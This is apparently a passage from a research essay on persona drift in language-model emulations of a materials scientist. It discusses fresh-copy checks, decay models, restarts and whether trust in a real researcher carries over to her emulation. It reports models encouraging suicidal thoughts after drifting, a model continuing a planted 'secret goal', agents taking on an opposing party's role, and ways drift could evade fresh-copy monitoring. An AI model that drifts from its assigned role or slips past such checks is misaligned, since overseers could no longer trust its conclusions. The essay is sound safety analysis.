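To test for this, the laboratory needs to know what the default assistant would say at the same point. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) replayed the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, to models with no persona, a sarcastic persona and a cold persona. Each persona could then be compared with the default turn by turn, although the study measured style rather than belief.

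But the default assistant may be right. If the assistant and the scientist read the same good evidence, both should move towards the truth, and so often towards each other. Drift also doesn't always lead to the default. In Arike and colleagues' study, agents drifted in both directions between seeking profits and cutting emissions.

When agents discuss a topic with each other, it is harder to tell whether a changed stance is drift or a change of mind. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents short personas with firm views on subsidies for electric cars. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds of questions. With discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents did, while GPT-4.1 agents remained in two separate camps. The researchers count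 any loss of the assigned stance under discussion as drift, but some of the agents may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments.

Human behaviour gives a rough idea of how much change is plausible. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that when people talked with personalised chatbots, the chatbots' stated positions moved about eight times as far as the people's (1.459 compared with 0.179). A simulated person who changes position that easily is probably not a faithful one, even if the arguments are good.

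### Asking the real scientist

The real materials scientist could judge some changes herself. But if the laboratory showed her the emulation's conclusion and its argument, she might accept a view she would never have reached alone. She might also reject a correct conclusion because she hadn't worked through the data. It would be better to give her the evidence and record her confidence before showing her the emulation's answer.

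Even then, a small disagreement would be weak evidence of drift, since people often answer the same question differently when asked again two weeks later. She also has time to review only a few claims, and the laboratory built the emulation to work on questions she hasn't studied. A fresh copy of the emulation could review the claims she can't.

### The fresh-copy test

In this test, the laboratory starts a new copy of the emulation with the original persona, gives it only the evidence from the run, and asks for its confidence in the same claim. It also gives the evidence to the default assistant. Suppose the results are as follows.

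| | Confidence in the claim | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation at the start | 30% | 0.43 |
| Fresh copy, given the evidence | 60% | 1.50 |
| Emulation at the end | 70% | 2.33 |
| Default assistant, given the evidence | 72% | 2.57 |

The emulation's confidence rose by 40 points, and the evidence explains 30 of them. The evidence multiplies the odds by 3.5, which raises confidence from 30% to 60%. Reaching 70% would require another modest piece of evidence, one that multiplied the odds by 1.56. The emulation saw no such evidence, so the remaining 10 points must come from something else.

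A pull towards the default assistant is one possibility. If F is the fresh copy's confidence, E the emulation's final confidence and D the default assistant's, the emulation has covered a share

λ = (E − F) / (D − F) = (70 − 60) / (72 − 60) ≈ 0.83

of the distance from the fresh copy to the default. But long runs might simply make the model more confident in whatever it is investigating. To tell these explanations apart, the laboratory needs claims on which the default assistant is less confident than the fresh copy. Suppose the fresh copy again reaches 60% but the default reaches only 45%. If the emulation ends at 50%, a pull towards the default is the better explanation. If it ends at 70% again, growing confidence is.

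The difference could also be chance. If several fresh copies gave answers between 50% and 70%, an emulation that answered 70% would be unremarkable. The laboratory should therefore use many fresh copies and, if it has the resources, also repeat the long run.

The 10 points could even reflect good reasoning. Over 3,000 steps, the emulation might have worked out that a faulty tester couldn't explain two of the failures. That inference supports the electrolyte claim without adding data, and a fresh copy might not make it. The laboratory could show the argument to another fresh copy, without the emulation's conclusion, and see whether its confidence rises to 70%. It should also try an equally fluent argument for the opposite view, because if the copy accepts both, its agreement is weak evidence that either is sound.

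### When the drifted agent chose the evidence

The fresh copy can detect drift only if the evidence it receives is sound. Suppose the emulation stopped using the second instrument at step 800 and then ran only experiments likely to support the electrolyte claim. A fresh copy that read those results might also reach 70%, so the test would show no unexplained change, even though a complete set of experiments might have justified only 50%.

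Choosing evidence in light of current beliefs isn't always a mistake. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) analyses an ideal investigator who uses a current belief to choose each observation, then updates the belief before choosing the next. But if drift changes the belief or the standards behind one choice, it can also affect every later choice. To detect this, the laboratory would have to start fresh copies from an earlier point in the run and let them choose their own experiments. For battery tests that take weeks, it might be able to compare only the experiments the copies propose.

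Summaries can also repeat evidence. If the emulation mentioned one reading in three progress notes, a fresh copy might treat it as three findings. If the copy starts at 30% confidence, a single result with a likelihood ratio of 2 justifies 46%, but counting it three times leads to 77%. This could well happen, since *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) cites Naphade's finding that paraphrases can outweigh distinct support. The fresh copy should therefore receive the original instrument files, with each measurement listed once.

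It shouldn't receive the emulation's full transcript, because Menon and colleagues found that a model can continue another agent's drift. But the transcript may also contain useful reasoning. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued runs by the more reliable Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Leaving out the transcript removes useful reasoning along with the drift, so the laboratory has to test important arguments separately.

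### Agents that rewrite their own personas

Some systems let an agent revise its persona openly, which at least shows when its self-description changed. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert without enough water for everyone. Each character had a fixed original profile and a current profile it could edit. Both listed its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. As in Smallville, characters reflected once the importance ratings of their new memories reached a threshold, and could then revise their current profile.

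In nine runs of up to 300 turns, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of these (24%) were about self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In three shorter runs, the researchers varied the threshold.

| Threshold | Characters who revised their profile | Average turn of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
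| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

This pattern is largely mechanical, because a lower threshold gives characters more chances to revise within 40 turns. But it means a laboratory that lets an emulated researcher edit her own profile also influences how quickly she changes.

The boundaries about self-deception may come from the model's training rather than the character's hard life in the desert. The model may have learned to write about honesty and self-examination whatever happens to its character. The prompts could also have encouraged change, because they showed the original and current profiles side by side and instructed characters to "become whoever you become". However, the reflection prompt also instructed them that most reflections should change nothing.

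Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without a no-persona control, in which agents with no assigned character live in the same desert. If those agents also devoted about a quarter of their new boundaries to self-deception, the assigned personas would not be needed to explain the pattern. To find out whether hardship mattered, they would need another control with plenty of water, and they have not yet run either control.

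Deaths also limit what the study can show. Hale, a water trader, revised his profile five times in one run but died before his first reflection in six others, so the recorded changes come only from characters who lived long enough to make them. The researchers didn't establish whether characters behaved differently after revising their profiles.

An editable profile could still help with the materials scientist. If she wrote in it, "I no longer check routine capacity readings on a second instrument," the laboratory could give a fresh copy the evidence available on that date and see whether it made the same change. But if she stopped checking without editing her profile, the laboratory would have to find the change in her logs.

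## Fidelity over time and the case for trusting an emulated researcher

How often a laboratory needs to check its simulated scientist depends on how quickly she could change, and the evidence on this comes from runs of very different lengths. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed chatbots for eight rounds, while the main coding session in Ding and colleagues' study lasted 9,643 agent steps.

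| Study and persona | Length of run | When drift appeared | Shape | Where it led | Did it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: instructions and simple traits | 8 rounds | Within the 8 rounds | Gradual on average | Away from the prompt, partly towards the partner's | Not tested, but repeating the prompt throughout helped |
| Leins and colleagues: students with ADHD | 28 turns | During the conversation | Gradual on average | Fewer symptoms | Slightly, after a full restatement |
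| Luz de Araujo and colleagues: fictional characters | 102 rounds | By round 7 in tasks, in the last rounds of interviews | Gradual on average | The default assistant | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues: no assigned persona | Up to 15 turns | When users raised emotional problems or AI consciousness | Followed the latest message | Away from the default assistant | Position moved both ways in one role-play |
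| Ding and colleagues: no assigned persona | Up to 9,643 steps | By step 25 in three of four Claude models | Early, then roughly level | Fewer of the assistant's disclaimers | Yes, after a short reminder |
| *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*: the agent Paul | 1 to 15 heartbeats | After one heartbeat without the persona prompt | Sudden | Claude, the default assistant | Yes, once the prompt returned |
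| Shekkizhar and colleagues: customers | Up to 12 turns per agent | Turn 7.6 on average | Scored as a single switch | The seller's role | Not tested |

None of these runs involved an emulated researcher, so any estimate for one is an inference.

The "gradual" entries describe averages, which can hide sudden changes. Suppose 100 simulated people each drop their persona all at once, at a random point in a 100-round conversation. Their average fidelity declines smoothly, although no individual's does. Li and colleagues averaged over 200 conversations, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues over eight characters and seven models. The opposite mistake is possible with the customers. The judge recorded only the first message that broke role, and so would have recorded a gradual decline as a sudden switch too.

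To know which kind of drift it faces, a laboratory has to plot each run separately. Ding and colleagues did this for all 57 sessions and found no steady trend or sudden jump within any session that their measurements could detect.

### How soon she might change

A round of chat has no fixed length in agent steps. In the 9,643-step session, one user turn covered about eight steps on average, but a laboratory might send the materials scientist a single request and leave her to work on it for 3,000 steps, and that whole run would count as one round.

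Agent steps are a better guide to her voice. Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the long session. The table shows the drift gap at six of those points. A positive gap means the model had lost some of the assistant's disclaimers.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
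| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about half a point, so small differences between rows mean little. In an earlier pilot with fewer answers, Haiku's gap after one step was +0.60. With more answers it was +0.24, which could be chance.

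If a simulated scientist's voice behaves like the assistant's register, it will change within about 25 steps or hardly at all. The change might make her sound more like a real scientist, since coding sessions made models more likely to state opinions. If her project is more like a series of user requests, the results for fictional characters would be a better guide, and she might sound noticeably more like an assistant by about the seventh request.

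Nobody has measured when her reasoning would change. It could change at the first decision, because a persona description may never have had much influence on the model's choices, as with many choices in *ANIMASK*. It could change at the first compaction, if her standards were recorded only in the history, or on the next turn after a scaffold loses her description. It might never change. Paul's persona held in every test that kept the prompt in place, although those tests looked for visible failures rather than changes in judgment.

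One result suggests that judgment could be more exposed to drift than it appears. Late in the coding session, Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 four instructions about the form of its answer. When the instruction fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer or specified JSON, the session made no difference. When it asked for a single command with no preamble, the answer was 13.8 times as long as it was after filler. When it asked for one sentence, the length hardly changed, but the content shifted to the subject of the session.

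Drift therefore appeared where the instruction left the model some freedom. Deciding whether a battery reading needs confirming leaves a lot of freedom. A laboratory could test its scientist late in a run with questions that have one exact answer, get perfect results, and learn little about her judgment.

### The inherited-trust argument

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives one version of the case for emulating researchers. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce. Given that the text in a prompt exists, the model predicts what would probably follow. The paper proposes using such a model to predict the most useful text humans would write, and its main example is the results of human AI safety research.

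They choose humans because the predicted author matters as much as the predictor. They consider it "highly unsafe" to ask a model to predict what another AI system would write, because that system might be dangerous. They compare this to trusting a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. A human researcher at least has a record that people can examine.

Applied to one particular researcher, the argument has four premises:

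1. The real researcher can be trusted to do this research.
2. At the start of the run, the model reasons and decides as she would.
3. The model continues to do so at every step that affects the conclusion.
4. Research done by something that reasons and decides as a trusted person would deserves the trust we would give her own.

It follows that the emulation's conclusion deserves the trust we would give hers.

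The trust in premise 1 rests on the materials scientist's record under ordinary conditions, with colleagues who object, reviewers who ask for more data and a night's sleep between decisions. That record doesn't show how well she would work alone for 3,000 steps. A perfect emulation would inherit any weaknesses she has when working that way.

Premise 4 leaves out accountability. Colleagues also trust the human researcher because she would have to answer for a mistake. An emulation that made the same decisions would have no career to lose, so a laboratory would need some other way to hold someone responsible for the result.

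Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with premise 2 using Evan Hubinger as the example. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer from a move away from the San Francisco Bay Area that Hubinger wanted to return to family. A model with more information, including that Hubinger grew up there, might infer an earthquake instead. A predictor with little information about someone fills the gaps with what people usually do. For an obscure scientist, it would fill them with what scientists usually do, and those gaps may include the habits for which the laboratory chose her.

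They also warn that a model may predict fiction when the user wants real research. A prompt that introduces a brilliant, sceptical scientist could easily be the opening of a novel, and scientists in novels tend to make their discovery before the end. The laboratory's simulated scientist has to be able to report that the cells failed for reasons she couldn't find.

Drift matters for premise 3. Hubinger and colleagues argue that trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner. They add that this requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting in each forward pass, the computation that produces one token. By this standard, setting up the right person at the beginning isn't enough.

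In principle, a laboratory could avoid the long run. One of their examples is to show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. The model would have to work out what happened to the researcher in between, but there would be no growing transcript in which a persona could fade. This might help with a purely theoretical question, but it wouldn't explain why a particular batch of cells fails early, because the answer depends on measurements the model hasn't seen. To get them, the model would have to use tools over many steps.

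Those steps also change the evidence about who is writing. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that no single solution existed. When they added a few words labelling the title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it wrote an introduction to a report that would offer one.

A long autonomous run adds thousands of lines of tool calls, scaffold messages and machine-formatted results. No human scientist leaves a transcript like that, so a good predictor might continue it as the work of an AI agent playing the scientist. The model would then be predicting an AI system, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. This extends their argument to agents they didn't discuss, and it assumes that today's models still work as predictors. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 whether that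 was true of models trained on human feedback.

### What an early test supports

Before the project begins, a laboratory might test its emulation by comparing the emulation's answers with the real scientist's. A good result supports premise 2, but it doesn't support premise 3 without some account of how fidelity changes over a run. Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude from their 102-round dialogues that a character's behaviour in the first round doesn't represent its behaviour later.

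*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* points out that many persistent systems treat an unbroken conversation as evidence that the same agent is still active. Paul's case shows that this evidence can mislead, since an agent could keep talking normally while identifying itself as Claude.

### Two models of decay

The simplest way to connect an early test to a later step is to assume that the model has the same small chance of losing the persona at every step and never regains it. If that chance is *h*, the probability that the persona survives *n* steps is

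S(*n*) = (1 − *h*)^*n*.

With a 0.1% risk of being lost at each step, the persona has an 82% chance of surviving 200 steps, a 50% chance of surviving 693, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of surviving 9,643.

The alternative is that drift happens early or not at all. If a share *q* of runs lose the persona within the first few steps and the rest keep it, then

S(*n*) = 1 − *q*

from that point on, however long the run lasts. The table compares the two with invented rates.

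| Agent steps | Constant risk of 0.1% per step | 30% of runs drift by step 25, none afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 9,643 | 0.00006 | 0.70 |

A laboratory that compared these two emulations after 200 steps would choose the one with constant risk. After about step 357, however, the other emulation is more likely to still behave like the scientist, and by step 3,000 the constant-risk emulation would almost certainly have stopped doing so.

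Early drift is easy to miss if the laboratory measures only once the run is under way. If the persona drifts before step 50 and then settles, a laboratory that takes its first measurement at step 50 will record a stable persona. Testing the emulated scientist only in a fresh chat also misses the drift, because the persona may change once the work begins. The laboratory needs to measure the persona before the first step and again soon after, and compare both results with the real scientist.

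### Which cases fit

The coding sessions are consistent with drift that happens early. Sonnet 4.6's gap was 0.68 at step 25 and 0.72 at step 100. If it had been growing towards 0.8 at a constant 0.1% per step, it would have been 0.02 at step 25 and 0.08 at step 100. When Ding and colleagues gave models the full text of a session instead of a short window, the gap changed by only 0.01 between the beginning and the end.

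A much higher constant risk could produce the same shape. At 7% per step, the gap would reach about 0.67 by step 25 and then level off, because little of the persona would remain to be lost. A flat line late in a run therefore doesn't show that the persona is safe, since it may already be gone.

The fictional characters fit neither model well. They kept fading over many rounds, as they would under a constant risk, but they faded sooner during tasks than during interviews, so a single rate per round can't describe both. Li and colleagues ran eight rounds, which is too few to distinguish a slow decline from an early one that was about to level off.

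The risk of a customer taking on the seller's role seems to have risen as the conversation went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customers who switched did so on average at turn 6.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and turn 8.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the risk kept rising, a long run would be worse than the constant-risk model predicts. But these conversations ended when the agents closed a deal, so the risk may have risen because a sale was closing rather than because time had passed. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 customers switched least often, and when they did, it was usually around turn 3 or 4.

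In Paul's case the risk came from the scaffold failing to resend the prompt, and more heartbeats didn't make that failure more likely. A better formula for such failures would use the number of events instead of the number of steps. If every resumption has a 2% chance of losing the persona, the agent has an 82% chance of keeping it through ten resumptions, whether they come 20 steps apart or 2,000. A laboratory with this problem should count how often its agent stops and restarts.

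Lu and colleagues' conversations suggest that a persona may not decay permanently. The model's position depended mostly on the latest message, so it could leave a persona and return to it. Suppose the scientist has a 0.1% chance of lapsing at each step and, after a lapse, a 1% chance of recovering at each step. Over a long run, she would be in character for about 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91% of the steps.

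Even if an emulated researcher makes 91% of her decisions in character, a conclusion may depend on a small number of them. If 20 widely spaced decisions determine the result, the chance that she makes all of them in character is only about 0.91^20 ≈ 0.15. The effects of a lapse can also persist after the model recovers. If the model discards a good measurement at step 800 and recovers at step 900, the measurement is still missing from everything that follows.

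Choosing between these models requires complete runs. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs keep the persona to the end, a laboratory would need 29 runs in a row without a failure (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If the risk of failure is the same at every step, about 1,400 clean tests of 200 steps would provide the same evidence about a 9,643-step run. If drift depends on events that happen only in long runs, short tests could not provide that evidence, however many the laboratory ran.

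### Restarting from a checked state

The obvious reply to premise 3 is to avoid long runs. The laboratory could stop the scientist every 200 steps, check her, and start a new copy with the original persona and the project's files, so that no copy works long enough to drift far.

If the risk of a lapse is a constant 0.1% per step, the scientist would be in character for an average of about 10% of a 9,643-step run without restarts, and about 91% with a restart every 200 steps. Restarts limit how long each lapse lasts, but they don't make a run with no lapses more likely. The chance of that is still about 1 in 15,000, because the model takes the same number of risky steps. The laboratory would still have to find the affected stretches and repeat the work done in them.

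Restarts are much less useful against early drift, because every new copy repeats the first steps, where the drift occurs. If 30% of copies drift by step 25, a run divided into 49 parts will have about 15 in which the scientist is out of character for most of the work. If the drift comes from the model and the kind of text it reads, as in the coding sessions, nearly every copy might drift. A new copy has to read the project's files before it can continue, and even unrelated coding sessions shifted the assistant's register.

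The handover can also pass drift on to the new copy. Menon and colleagues found that agents often continued the drift of a run they had taken over. If a scientist had stopped confirming her readings, her notes would describe single readings as established results, and the new copy would have no reason to doubt them. The handover therefore requires checking the persona and also tracing each accepted result in the transferred state back to its measurements.

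Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a gentler alternative in which the software retrieves only the parts of the history relevant to the current question and supplies them with the persona description. This would keep the context short at every step, but the software would then determine which of her past doubts were relevant.

A reminder takes less work than a restart, and its effect can last. Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder once and found that it was just as effective after 20 further exchanges with Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 5, it still worked well about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal worked much less well, and its effect faded towards zero. Reminding the materials scientist to find out why the cells fail might therefore do little to maintain her persona, while reminding her how she treats evidence could do more.

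Even this reminder didn't preserve everything equally well. On tasks with strict formatting rules, it raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 82% to 95% immediately, but to only 85% about 100 messages later. Frequent reminders can also make conversations disordered, as happened when Shekkizhar and colleagues refreshed the agents' roles every few turns.

### Checking against fresh copies

A defender of the argument could accept that drift happens and rely on detecting it. The laboratory would periodically give fresh copies of the scientist the same evidence as the long-running copy and investigate any conclusion on which they differed.

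This test works well for slow decay, since a copy at step 0 hasn't had time to lose the persona, but it works poorly for early drift. If reading 25 steps of laboratory logs is enough to change the model, the fresh copy will change as it reads the evidence and then agree with the original. Their agreement would show that the model behaves consistently, but it wouldn't show that the model behaves like the scientist.

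Fresh copies therefore support premise 3 only if premise 2 already holds under working conditions. To establish that, the laboratory needs the real scientist's decisions on problems presented as they would appear in a run, including the logs, tool output and half-finished analyses. An interview in a clean chat can't replace those decisions.

### Falling back to the default assistant

The boldest reply is that drift doesn't matter much, because a model that stops emulating the materials scientist becomes a helpful, honest assistant that its developer has worked hard to make safe. The laboratory would lose her style and perhaps some of her insight, but her replacement would not be dangerous.

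There is evidence for part of this. Lu and colleagues found that three models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions, but to 65% to 89% when a prompt first assigned them a persona likely to comply. In a further experiment with Qwen, replies near the assistant end of their axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that fictional characters refused more harmful requests as they faded, so a simulated villain becomes safer as it reverts to the assistant.

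These tests measured whether a model would help with tasks such as a ransomware attack, not whether it would accept a convenient result too early. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor who gradually slips from asking questions into giving explanations. The explanations may all be correct, but the student no longer gets the lesson the tutor was there to provide. Similarly, an assistant persona that replaces the materials scientist could write a clear, harmless report that lacks the one check she would have insisted on.

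Lu and colleagues also found that "generalist" was one of the roles most similar to the default assistant in all three models. In Gemma, the assistant's closest traits included calm, methodical and conscientious. Such a character might do respectable research, but a laboratory that emulates a particular scientist wants something a conscientious generalist wouldn't provide.

The reply also changes whose trustworthiness is at issue. The inherited-trust argument starts from a person's record, which is no longer relevant once the model has reverted to the assistant. The laboratory is then trusting the developer's training. Falling back to the assistant is harmless only if that training is good enough for the assistant to finish the project unsupervised. But in that case the laboratory could have used the assistant from the start, and the emulation adds nothing to the case for safety.

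A defender can reasonably answer that the laboratory trusts the scientist's persona to improve the research and the assistant's training to set a minimum standard of conduct if the persona fails. This is a sensible design, but it gives up the argument that the emulation can be trusted because the scientist can. It needs separate evidence about the assistant, and the laboratory should not put her name on the results.

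It also works only when the model drifts toward the assistant persona. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, the simulated customers instead took on the role of the party they were supposed to bargain with. The assistant persona isn't stable either. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model to it only loosely. In one of their conversations, Llama began as the default assistant, drifted away from that persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

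How much to trust the assistant depends on what kind of character training has produced. Marks and colleagues think that the assistant still draws on characters from the first phase of training. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning for it, including a mention of a "secret goal". In its continuation, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this goal, and they think the model drew on familiar fictional AIs.

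In another example, closer to a long run, Marks and colleagues cite a report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Nobody had assigned it an anxious persona. A laboratory that counts on the assistant to take over at step 2,000 would need to know how the assistant behaves after 2,000 difficult steps.

Marks and colleagues leave open the possibility that something other than the character also influences the model's choices. A test of the character's traits would not detect that influence, whether the character is the assistant or the scientist.

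A narrower form of the inherited-trust argument avoids some of these difficulties. The laboratory could list the decisions on which a conclusion depends, such as which cells to exclude and which readings to accept, and ask the real scientist to make each one from the original data before she sees what the emulation chose. Premise 3 would then have to hold only for those decisions, and she would have tested it directly. Making 20 such decisions might take her a few days, while the whole project would take her months. The list would also need checking, because an emulation that no longer considers using a second instrument may not record that it could have used one.
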